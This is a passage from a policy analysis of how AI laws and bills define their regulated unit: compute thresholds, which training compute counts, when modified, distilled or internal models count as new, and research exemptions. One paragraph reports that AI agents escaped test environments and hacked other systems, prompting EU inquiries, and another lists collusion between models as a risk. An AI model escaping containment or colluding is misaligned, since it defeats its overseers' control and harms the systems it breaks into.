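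Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced the SAFE AI Act in November and have since released a discussion draft. The announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), refers to frontier models and frontier labs without giving a threshold for either. The draft would place government evaluators inside companies to test each model before the company uses it internally or releases it.

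The draft would also let the government limit "the rate of growth in capabilities" or the inputs to developing frontier models. Unlike a threshold for a single model, a growth limit requires an earlier model for comparison, so a company would gain by choosing the strongest one it could. A limit on a company's total inputs would be harder to avoid than a single-model threshold by dividing the work between runs, since two runs of 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations use as much compute as one run of 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

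### The units side by side

| Law or bill | Unit and threshold | What counts together | Duties for each model or system | Duties for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systems | A system with a high-risk use; no size threshold | The parts of a system, under its intended purpose | Risk management, documentation, human oversight | Quality-management system |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A model; 10<sup>23</sup> operations as a rough guide, 10<sup>25</sup> for presumed systemic risk | Everything the provider does to the model from its large pre-training run onwards | Documentation and data summary; with systemic risk, also evaluation, mitigation, incident reports and security | Copyright policy; a safety framework under the voluntary code |
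| California SB 53 | A model above 10<sup>26</sup>, then a developer with over $500 million in revenue last year | Compute: the original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Revenue: affiliates | Transparency report, incident reports | If large: risk framework for its frontier models, summaries of internal-use risks |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | As in California, plus persons "acting in concert" | As in California, with incident reports due in 72 hours | As in California, plus registration and a share of costs |
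| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | A model above 10<sup>26</sup>, then a developer by revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Compute: much as in California. Revenue and spending: affiliates | Disclosures on models, including after substantial changes | If large: framework and yearly audit. If very large: outside assessment too |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models; threshold unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Approval before release | Unconfirmed |
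| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Frontier models and their developers; threshold unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Government testing before internal use or release | Safety framework, possible limits on growth or inputs |

### What splitting could gain

Suppose a company earns more than $500 million a year and it costs 10 units to set up a risk framework, 2 to assess each frontier model and 1 to report on it. The company's first frontier model then costs 13 and its second costs 3. If the performance or time lost by staying below the threshold is worth 5, the company gains 8 by keeping its first model below and loses 2 by doing the same with its second. Under the state laws, the incentive to stay below the threshold is therefore strongest for a company that has not yet trained a frontier model, because it can still avoid setting up the framework.

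Staying below the threshold would often cost far more than 5, because a model is harder to divide than a tank farm. ITC's three groups of tanks held as much under separate permits as they would have under one. Two models trained with 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations each usually can't replace one trained with 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, because both have to learn the same basics. A developer gains more from staying below the threshold if it can divide the computation behind a single model, or if several small models together work almost as well as a large one.

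Burdensome duties on each model also give developers a reason to bundle releases. If every approval under the MONITOR Act took three months, a developer with four releases a year would want to combine them, or present later ones as updates to an already approved model. A company-wide framework doesn't create this incentive, because the company writes it once however many models it has.

A developer could also reduce its obligations by splitting the company. In California, a frontier developer whose revenue falls below $500 million no longer needs a framework, but it must still produce transparency and incident reports. In New York, it also escapes the attorney general's civil penalties, which apply only to large developers. Moving the laboratory into a subsidiary would not achieve this, because the parent's revenue still counts. The owners would have to give up control, and neither state's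 list of definitions includes that word. If AI regulators read it as narrowly as the EPA has in air permitting since 2018, a laboratory that relied on one large investor for its money and computers could still count as a separate company.

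## Which computation counts towards one model?

Flint Hills' oil terminal stayed under the 40-ton threshold for sulphur dioxide only because the company left maintenance emissions out of its figure. AI developers similarly have to choose what to include when they add up training compute. Producing one model may involve failed attempts, data generated by other models, and a larger model used to teach it. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations means little until a rule specifies whether the compute used for each of these counts.

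Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to pre-train a model and 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> for reinforcement learning. The developer also trains the model using a teacher model, which it had trained with 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. It uses another 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on other versions of the model that it tries and drops.

| What the count includes | Added (× 10<sup>26</sup>) | Running total (× 10<sup>26</sup>) | Over the line? |
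|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 0.7 | 0.7 | No |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.2 | 0.9 | No |
| Training the teacher | 0.4 | 1.3 | Yes |
| Discarded branches | 0.3 | 1.6 | Yes |

The developer has done the same work in every row, so whether the law covers the model depends only on the accounting rule. Counting the computation used for either the teacher or the discarded branches would put the total over the threshold.

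### The narrow count and the wide count

The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute sets out the narrow count. The Forum, an association of large AI developers, would leave out discarded branches because the final model does not explicitly include anything from them. It would also leave out recomputation, in which a developer calculates intermediate results twice to save memory, because this does not improve the model. If a product combines separately trained models, such as a chat model and a safety filter, the Forum would count each one by itself. The brief does not mention teacher models. A developer that followed it could report 0.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> in the example and stay outside the rules.

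Casper and colleagues want almost the opposite. The first of their seven principles is to count all the computation the developer uses on the way to the final system, even if the finished model didn't strictly need it. That includes generating data, training teacher models and pursuing approaches that fail, so the total for the example is 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

Distillation worries Casper and colleagues most, because a student model can learn a lot from a good teacher model with little training of its own. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the early student model DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Casper and colleagues give the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek made partly by distilling a stronger model, R1. V3's widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the cost of training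 R1.

They also want separate thresholds for cost and compute, and would regulate a model that exceeds either. A developer can avoid computation by paying for human-written data, or save money by using machine-written data, which takes a lot of computation to produce. The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered only models that exceeded both a cost and a compute threshold, so a low figure on either was enough to stay out. The remaining procedural principles allow reasonable estimates, require itemised reports, and have regulators update the thresholds and counting standards regularly.

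Their wide count exempts open resources, such as a base model that another company lets anyone download, because records of how these resources were built are often poor and every developer can start from them anyway. If the base model in the example were another company's free release, its 0.7 would not count and the total would fall from 1.6 to 0.9. But a developer could then avoid counting its own half-finished model by publishing it. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators still count anything the developer itself released recently, for instance in the six months before work on the new model began. If the developer had released the base model in that period, the total would still be 1.6. Regulators would also count a formal partner's recent release, because Casper and colleagues treat formal partners as one developer.

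Their other exemption is for work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, because they do not want a compute threshold to discourage it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, advises against exempting safety training, because it can also make a model more capable and the two effects are hard to separate. The exemption seems to make little difference so far. By the study's rough estimate, supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3 405B, which trained the model on examples of good answers, took about 1 percent as much compute as its pre-training. Exempting part of that would matter only to a developer very close to the threshold.

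Which computation to count depends partly on the purpose of the count. Two developers might build identical models, one at the first attempt and the other after three failures. A count meant to predict what a model can do should exclude the failures, but one meant to find developers with enough resources to reach the frontier should include them, because a small company could not have paid for those attempts.

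The computation used to train a teacher model is harder to assign. Some of the teacher's ability passes to the student, but, as Erben and colleagues point out, nobody knows how to convert that share into operations. A teacher can also have many students. If the developer in the example used its teacher for five models and counted the teacher's training in full each time, one training run of 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would add 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> to the developer's total across the five models.

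### What the EU and California include

The EU AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> applies to "cumulative" compute, and a recital gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission tells providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The exclusions bring this rule much closer to the narrow count than its wording suggests. Providers need not count compute used for training a teacher model, training the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning, running evaluations, or recomputation. They can also leave out research that helped only through the lessons people drew from it. This last exclusion would cover most discarded branches, but not those whose weights or data went into the final model.

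The AI Office's spring draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), used a time cutoff that excluded research and test runs before the large pre-training run. Casper and colleagues read the draft as supporting their view that the computation used to train teacher models should count. The final guidelines did not count it, which left open the loophole they considered most important to close.

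The teacher's output still counts, however. If a provider trains a model on synthetic data that is not public, it must include the computation that produced the data, even for samples it threw away. Generating text takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, compared with 6 in training. Suppose the teacher in the example has 400 billion parameters and writes 2.5 trillion tokens for the student. This takes 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and raises the total from 0.9 to 0.92 × 10<sup>26</sup>. If the teacher writes ten times as much and the developer keeps only the best tenth, the generation takes 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and the total is 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>. (All these totals are far above the EU's own threshold. They show what its method of counting would do at the American one.)

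Generating synthetic data came to about 25 percent of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, according to Epoch AI, which describes that model as an extreme case. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because providers may be unable to tell it from other public data. For models below the systemic-risk level, it counts only computation that directly changes the weights. Computation used to generate private synthetic data therefore counts towards the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold but not towards the rough 10<sup>23</sup> test for a general-purpose model.

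California's SB 53 is much less detailed. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the total "shall include" the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The law does not mention teacher models, synthetic data or discarded branches, and nothing in the definition settles whether they count. A regulator could argue that "include" introduces an incomplete list. A developer at 0.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations could reply that the legislature named the items it wanted counted.

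California's law is also hard to apply when a developer starts from somebody else's base model. The compute from the original training run counts towards the model's total, but whether someone is a frontier developer depends on how much compute they used themselves. The same problem arises when two subsidiaries train one model in turn. The EU adds the compute used to produce any weights that a provider starts from or merges into its model.

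Adding up the compute used to train each component can overstate what a combined model can do. Erben and colleagues imagine a developer that combines ten existing models, each trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, into one. The sum is 10<sup>26</sup>, but the combined model may have no new abilities. They would count only the largest component, at 10<sup>25</sup>. They accept that developers could then combine models to hide compute, but they had seen no evidence of this.

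| Item | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | EU, towards 10<sup>25</sup> | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | In | In | In | In |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | In | In, except safety-only work | In | In |
| Generating synthetic data | Not addressed | In | In, unless the data is public | Not addressed |
| Training a teacher | Not addressed | In, unless the teacher is an exempt open model | Out | Not addressed |
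| Discarded branches | Out | In | Out if they yielded only lessons | Not addressed |
| Somebody else's base model | In if the developer combines it with others and trains the result | Out if open, in if bought or from a partner | In | In for the model, unclear for the developer |
| Total in the example (× 10<sup>26</sup>) | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.9 plus the teacher's output | 0.9 on the listed items |

### How exact the total can be

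Even with an agreed list of items, two honest estimates can fall on different sides of a threshold. One method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reached in practice. The other starts from the model's size and training data, as the 6ND formula does. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. If one gives 0.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> in the example, the other might give 1.26 × 10<sup>26</sup>. They would require both and take the geometric mean:

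√(0.9 × 1.26) ≈ 1.06

This puts the model just over the threshold. The Commission instead lets providers choose their method and asks for an estimate that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30 percent. A provider that reports 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations could therefore be within the margin when the true figure is 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above the EU threshold. Providers must document their assumptions, so the Commission could at least check whether the errors always favour the provider. The Forum's brief is stricter and accepts only approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent.

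The computation used in reinforcement learning is easy to undercount because a model has to produce attempts before it can learn from them. According to Erben and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations to generate each move and only 10<sup>11</sup> to train on it. A formula that covered only the training step would miss more than 99 percent of the computation. Erben and colleagues would count both steps, since the moves depended on what the program had learned so far and would have been of little use for training another model. The ratio of generation to training may be much smaller for language models, because AlphaGo Zero searched through many possible futures before each move.

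A cloud company can estimate how much compute one customer used on one cluster, as *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes, but compute spread over many sites or suppliers is harder to add up.

### Whether compute still tracks capability

Even a perfect count of training compute would become a poorer guide to a model's abilities as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved each year, the example model, at 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> on the widest count, could have an equally capable successor a year later at 0.8 × 10<sup>26</sup>. No accounting rule would put the successor above the current threshold, so covering it would require a lower one.

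In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned early on that laws built around the scale of pre-training would lose their effect as companies turned to reasoning. Part of the argument relied on reports, disputed at the time, that the largest pre-training runs had begun to disappoint. But the problem arises even if pre-training has not stalled, as long as other methods add ability with much less compute.

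The best-known case is OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. An article by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team compared it with GPT-4o. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1 scored 77. On difficult mathematics problems, the scores were 50 and 95 percent. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. In the example, then, moving from 0.9 to 0.97 × 10<sup>26</sup> could matter far more than moving from 0.7 to 0.9.

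In this comparison, Epoch AI was guessing both that o1 was built on GPT-4o and how much compute the extra training used. The version of o1 it used also spent more compute on each answer, so some of the gain came from inference, which a training total would not include. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner case. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model.

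Small models give similar results on narrow tests. Erben and colleagues describe one with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on school mathematics problems rose from 45 to 68 percent after further training that used about 2 percent of its original training compute. Models once needed around 34 billion parameters to reach 80 percent on that test. However, small models still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects, and a law about general-purpose models mostly concerns breadth. Erben and colleagues also find that compute predicts average performance over many tasks better than performance on any one task. A compute threshold may therefore be a fair guide to overall ability but a poor one to a specific danger, such as skill at finding security flaws.

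Part of the problem could correct itself, because every standard in the table counts reinforcement learning, so totals will rise as developers use more computation for it. But the totals don't reflect that an operation used for reasoning may improve a model more than one used for pre-training. A regulator could account for this by giving reinforcement learning extra weight. With a weight of three, the example would come to (0.7 + 3 × 0.2) × 10<sup>26</sup> = 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, before counting any of the teacher's computation. However, nobody knows the right weight, and it probably depends on how good the base model was.

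Inference is harder to include. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that the EU's threshold, the revoked US executive order and the UK's code of practice all leave it out. In Ansari's illustration, which is not based on measurements, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that can make repeated attempts and reason at length.

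Adding inference to the training total would not solve this, because a weak model with a hundred million users can consume more compute than a strong one with a thousand. The relevant quantity is how much compute the system can use on a single task, which the customer may choose after release. Tools such as web search and coding environments also make the system more capable without further training.

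### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that a threshold should identify models that warrant further scrutiny. Regulators would then require notification, evaluations and risk assessments, and the results would help determine which safeguards a model needs. Epoch AI makes a similar case despite its criticisms of thresholds, and Ansari calls them a useful "pre-screen".

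Using the compute threshold as a filter for further evaluation is a good answer to the complaint that some models above it are harmless. Their developers do some unnecessary paperwork and testing, and the evaluations should show that little more is needed. It is a weaker answer for a dangerous model below the threshold, because the filter never sends it to the evaluations that would reveal the danger. Epoch AI expects the most capable models to keep coming from the largest compute budgets, but it also warns that if reasoning training stays as efficient as it has been, a future model could use a fraction of the threshold compute and still far exceed the abilities the threshold was meant to catch.

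The defence therefore works better in the EU, where the Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, than in California, where the law gives nobody that power. So the choice between the narrow and wide counts matters more in California.

Erben and colleagues would use the threshold to identify the ten to twenty most advanced models, not models at a fixed level of ability. One of their options is to set it at a tenth of the largest known training run. If that run took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the example model would exceed it on pre-training alone. Efficiency gains that reach every developer would weaken this threshold less than a fixed one, because it compares models with their contemporaries. It would still miss a developer that gets unusually good results from distillation or inference. The regulator would also need a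 reliable figure for the largest run, counted by the same rules as everyone else's.

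## When does a changed or combined model count as a new one?

Developers usually turn one base model into several. They may fine-tune copies of it, distil a version that is cheaper to run, and sell a product that combines them. If each of these counts as a new model, the developer must repeat the same duties for every one, but if they all count as one model, a single safety report can cover products with quite different abilities.

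The table shows later changes to a hypothetical base model. Its developer pre-trained it with 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is above the thresholds in both the EU and California.

| What happens next | In the EU | In California |
|---|---|---|
| The developer saves a half-trained copy and resumes later | Same model | Same model, and all the training counts |
| The developer fine-tunes it for medicine | Same model, perhaps with an updated report | New report only if "substantially modified" |
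| Another company fine-tunes it | New provider if it uses more than a third of the original compute | Usually no duties for that company |
| The developer distils a small version | Unclear | Unclear |
| The developer routes questions between this model and others | New or changed system, but no new model | No new model |
| The developer runs a team of agents on it | Same model, perhaps with an updated report | Probably nothing new |

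### The developer's own versions

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights partway through training, belongs to the same model, like any later version from the same provider. Even if the developer spent another 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations on reinforcement learning, it would still have one model, because the original provider's later work never creates a new one, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary. (The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.)

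Later versions never count as new models, so releasing one doesn't trigger a new assessment. Another rule has to determine when the developer must test again.

For companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, that rule is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the Code's English text. Before release, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. More training, new tools or more computing power per answer can be grounds for an update. If the signatory deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version.

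California's SB 53 requires a transparency report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The text that AGORA reproduces does not define the phrase. A large developer must explain in its published risk framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. It must follow that framework, even if its test is strict, but it can rewrite the test if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so they don't have to publish a test.

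A test for substantial change also needs a point of comparison. Suppose a developer treats a gain of 5 points on a test of dangerous knowledge as substantial, then releases five updates that each add 3 points. No update qualifies if each is compared with the version just before it, but the second qualifies if it is compared with the last version the developer reported on, because the total gain is then 6 points. The same problem arose with the tanks at the Houston terminal. SB 53 leaves the choice of comparison to the developer.

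The Code is better on this point because companies must judge whether the explanation in the existing report still holds, and small changes add up against a fixed explanation. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. However, each company makes this judgement itself, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) warns that a provider could treat each small change as immaterial and never reassess their combined effect.

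### When somebody else changes the model

Many companies fine-tune models they did not build. The EU guidelines treat such a company as the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the change must use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the base model in the example, the threshold is 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says companies will exceed it only in exceptional circumstances.

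A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the company takes on the full set of systemic-risk duties.

The Commission chose a fraction because further training on the same amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed number would therefore catch modest changes to large models and miss drastic changes to small ones. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a fixed number. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the bill's final wording covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and cost more than $10 million. For the example model, the European and Californian compute thresholds are close. For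 a base model ten times larger, the European threshold would rise to 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, while the Californian one would have stayed at 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. SB 53 has no separate test for fine-tuning.

The one-third test has at least three weaknesses. First, a little training can change a model a great deal. The reasoning training behind o1 and R1-Zero, for example, probably took no more than about a fifth of their base models' pre-training compute. A company that gave somebody else's model either kind of training would fall below the one-third threshold. The Commission could still treat the company as a provider, because the threshold is only an indication of a significant change, but the company would have good reason to rely on the published number.

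Successive changes by different companies are another problem. One company could add 3.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to the example model and pass the result to a second company, which adds the same amount. Together they have added 65 percent of the original compute, but each has added less than a third. The guidelines' passage on modifiers does not mention this case.

The third weakness is that the cutoff can depend on whether the developer discloses its compute. A company that doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it has to use a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk. A customer that spends 10<sup>25</sup> operations on the example model is therefore well below the cutoff if the developer discloses its compute. If the developer doesn't, the customer is well above the cutoff and can take on legal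 duties as a result.

It may also be unclear who modified the model. Many customers fine-tune a model through the developer's online service and never hold the weights. The guidelines suggest that control of the weights may be an important factor in such cases. If the developer counts as the modifier, the customer's version is part of the developer's model.

### Small copies, routers and teams of agents

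A distilled version is the hardest case. The guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it difficult to tell where one model ends and another begins, and they give this as a reason to define "model" broadly. Under a broad definition, a student that a developer distils from its own base model is the same model, so the base model's compute counts towards it. But the Commission's rules for counting compute let a provider leave out the training of a teacher, which makes sense only if the student is a separate model. A student that took 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations of its own is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold if it counts as the same model, but may be below it if it counts as a separate one.

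The student model's own training falls far short of California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A regulator could argue that the student is a substantially modified version of the base model and therefore needs a transparency report. The developer could reply that it trained a new set of weights and did not modify the base model.

Now suppose the developer sells a chat product with a router, a program that sends easy questions to two cheaper models and hard ones to the base model. The cheaper models each took 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. All three models exceed the EU's threshold, but only the base model exceeds California's. The router adds almost no training, so it creates no new general-purpose model in either place. In the EU, the product is a system with its own rules, which apply in addition to the duties for each model.

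Changing the router can still change the product a good deal. If the base model used to answer one question in twenty and now answers half of them, an ordinary customer has a much more capable product, although none of the models in it has changed. The Code deals with this indirectly. Signatories must evaluate a model under the conditions in which they expect people to use it, including the surrounding software and tools. They must also update the Model Report if the model's place in a larger system changes materially. Each assessment still covers only one model, so a danger that arises only from the combination could be missing from all three reports.

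In a team of agents, several copies of a model divide up a task, use tools and check each other's work. Ansari argues that the team's ability lies in the surrounding software as much as in the model. The Code lists access to other AI models and collusion between models as possible sources of risk, so a signatory should at least consider them. Under SB 53, the test is whether the developer has substantially modified the model. Giving ten copies a shared workspace and a web browser doesn't change the weights, so a developer could reasonably conclude that no new report is required, unless its own framework sets a wider test.

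### One report for several models

The broad European definition makes bundling easier, though most worries about units of regulation concern splitting. The Code lets a signatory write one Model Report for several models if the assessment of one makes no sense without the others. More generally, when a signatory assesses a model's risks, "model" covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and the ones in wide use. The report must describe how the versions differ in their risks and safeguards.

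This list is sensible because abilities and safeguards need different treatment. If the strongest version, tested without safeguards, can't help somebody make a biological weapon, a weaker version probably can't either, so one test can cover both unless the developer has fine-tuned the weaker one on biology. Safeguard test results don't carry over between versions. If a public version answers 2 percent of dangerous requests and a version for approved laboratories answers 60 percent, neither figure describes the other product, and the average of 31 percent doesn't describe either one.

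Anthropic's joint release in November 2026, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, raises this question. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the pair's documentation in *Fable and Mythos 5.2: The System Card*. A system card is a developer's account of a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, and SB 53 accepts one as a transparency report. The law doesn't rule out a shared card, but it requires the release date, intended uses and restrictions of "the frontier model", in the singular. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of the risks from that model. If both models are above the threshold, each therefore needs its own entries, even in a shared document.

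Under the Code, the answer depends on how the two models are related. If they are versions of one model, the report has to explain how they differ. If they are separate models, they can share a report only if the assessment of one depends on the other. In either case, a reader needs to know which model each test used, whether that model's safeguards were on, and whether outside testers had access to both models. Otherwise, the reader could take a good result for one model as applying to both.

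The Code has another form of bundling for what it calls "similarly safe or safer" models. A signatory compares a new model with a reference model it has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, within a negligible margin, and must not create any materially different way for serious harm to happen. The comparison is between single versions, so a signatory cannot choose the best features of several.

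Signatories to the Code of Practice have fewer obligations for a model that qualifies as comparably safe. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that signatories must normally have independent external evaluators assess a model, but not if it has already been proven comparably safe. For such a model, they also don't have to publish summaries of the framework and report, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The six-monthly update isn't required either if the model qualifies for every systemic risk the signatory has identified.

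A developer could try to build a chain of models, each only slightly more capable than the last, since the Code allows minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk. The Code limits such chains by requiring a reference model to have undergone the full risk assessment itself, though the signatory can reuse any earlier work that is still appropriate. Models that were on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as references without that assessment, provided there is no other reason to think their risks unacceptable. This exception should matter less over time, since few new models will be as weak as those from early 2025.

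The case for bundling is nonetheless strong. Casper and colleagues point out that two models may differ only by a little fine-tuning, and that applying the same requirements to both may be redundant and impractical. They suggest that policymakers might regulate developers or model families instead. If a full assessment costs 2 units, assessing ten near-identical versions separately costs 20. One full assessment and nine quick checks at 0.2 each cost 3.8, and the developer could spend some of the difference on testing the strongest version more thoroughly. Separate assessments could also lead developers to put off small safety fixes, because they would have to repeat every test after each change.

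But Casper and colleagues also say that near-identical models behave similarly "often, but not always", and they don't propose a way to find the exceptions. The quick checks have to find them, and are worth having only if a surprising result leads to a full assessment of that version.

### Models that never leave the company

All these tests work best when a company releases a model, because the regulator then has something to examine. Kwon and Casper studied models that a company uses only internally, for example to write code or design experiments. Such a model often has fewer safeguards and wider permissions than a public one. It may be able to change the company's software or start training runs, and it can help build the models that the company later releases. Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules, the California and New York laws, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act,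 a US Senate bill from September 2025, and found three kinds of gaps.

It is unclear how far the rules cover a model that its developer uses internally. California and New York define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use does not require a public transparency report. Large developers must still address internal use in their frameworks and review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of employees, the number of months or how much the company depends on the results. The Senate bill would require developers to hand over code, data and weights on request, but its ban on deployment without compliance would apply only once a model leaves the developer's custody.

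Companies assess a model at one moment and then keep changing it. In one of Kwon and Casper's examples, a company assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March it may be a much more capable system, although no single day's change was large enough to report. California requires developers to summarize internal-use risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose. That limits the delay, but the system may have changed again before anyone reads the summary. Teams can also adapt one assessed model into many internal variants, without the public version numbers that would let an outsider count them.

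The remaining gap is that a regulator learns about an internal model mostly from its owner, while customers, journalists and competitors can all examine a public one. The state laws require summaries of risk assessments, not the test results behind them. In the EU, the detailed Model Report is due only when a company places the model on the market, so for a purely internal model the AI Office mainly gets the general safety framework and reports of serious incidents. A regulator with the power to demand more can use it only if it knows there is something to ask for.

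Kwon and Casper's evidence is the wording of the laws. They do not show that any company has kept a model internal to avoid a duty, and companies have plenty of other reasons to do so. Still, the comparison identifies an easy form of relabelling, in which a company could describe a model as a research project while its engineers rely on it every day. Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on what a model does, such as work the company relies on, whatever the company calls it. A regulator would have trouble checking this from outside. Duties could instead begin once a company has used a set total amount of computing power to run an internal model, which would be easier to verify but would match the risk less closely.

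### Does the research exemption cover dangerous tests?

The EU AI Act excludes research in three places. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Article 2(6) excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

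Kwon and Casper read these exclusions narrowly. They think Article 2(6) is meant for cases such as models that scientists build to study safety, not for systems that speed up a company's commercial work. In their view, Article 2(8) covers what happens before any deployment. They count using a system inside the company as deployment, because the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes a provider's own use. Ansari cites a legal study that also found only narrow exceptions for internal systems, but adds that nobody has worked out how the duties would apply in practice.

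Testing raises a harder question than daily use. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). Some lawyers consider such testing exempt as research, according to the same article. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

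The plain wording of the exclusion supports the lawyers' reading. A company that tests an unreleased model is doing "testing" before it places the model on the market, and the exclusion does not depend on how dangerous the test is. The reading also makes practical sense, because companies need to find out what a model can do before they release it, and a heavy burden on tests could lead them to run fewer.

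Other parts of the European rules are hard to reconcile with a complete exemption. A provider may have to notify the Commission before training ends, and the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies throughout the model's life, starting with pre-training. Signatories to the Code also agree to continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable. The companies could answer that these duties concern models being developed for the market, and that the Code is voluntary.

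The guidelines also count internal use as placing a model on the market if the company uses the model for processes that are essential to a product for others or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that runs part of a public service would qualify even if customers had no direct access to it, while a model in a sealed test environment probably would not.

The definition of a version may matter more than any of this. Both exclusions for unreleased models end when the model goes on the market, and the guidelines treat every later version from the same provider as the same model unless it comes from a new large pre-training run. So if a company tests an upgrade of a model it already sells, the Commission could argue that the model has been on the market all along and the exclusions no longer apply. On this reading, the exclusions would protect tests of newly pre-trained models, whose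 abilities the company knows least about, but not tests of upgrades to familiar ones.

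## Have AI companies already adjusted to regulatory thresholds?

A gap in a law shows how a company could reduce its duties, but not that any company has done so. The evidence of what companies have done comes from the gas turbines that power data centres, the chips Nvidia designed for China, and the amount of computation developers use to train their models.

A claim that a company adjusted to a threshold needs evidence of a motive, a mechanism and an effect. The evidence of motive is strong if the company's statements or records link its decision to the rule. The mechanism is the change that takes the activity outside the rule, and the effect is the extra pollution or computing power that escapes regulation as a result.

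| Evidence | Motive | Mechanism | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for data centres | Moderate: an exemption saved xAI months, but it may have wanted only speed | Strong: a state exempted large turbines as mobile and temporary | Moderate: there are figures for potential emissions but not for actual ones |
| Chips for China | Strong: Nvidia said its chip met the government's test | Strong: one specification dropped below the limit | Moderate: a Chinese laboratory trained a leading model on them |
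| Models below 10<sup>26</sup> operations | No direct evidence | Possible, but nobody has shown it | Unknown |

### A data centre and its power plant

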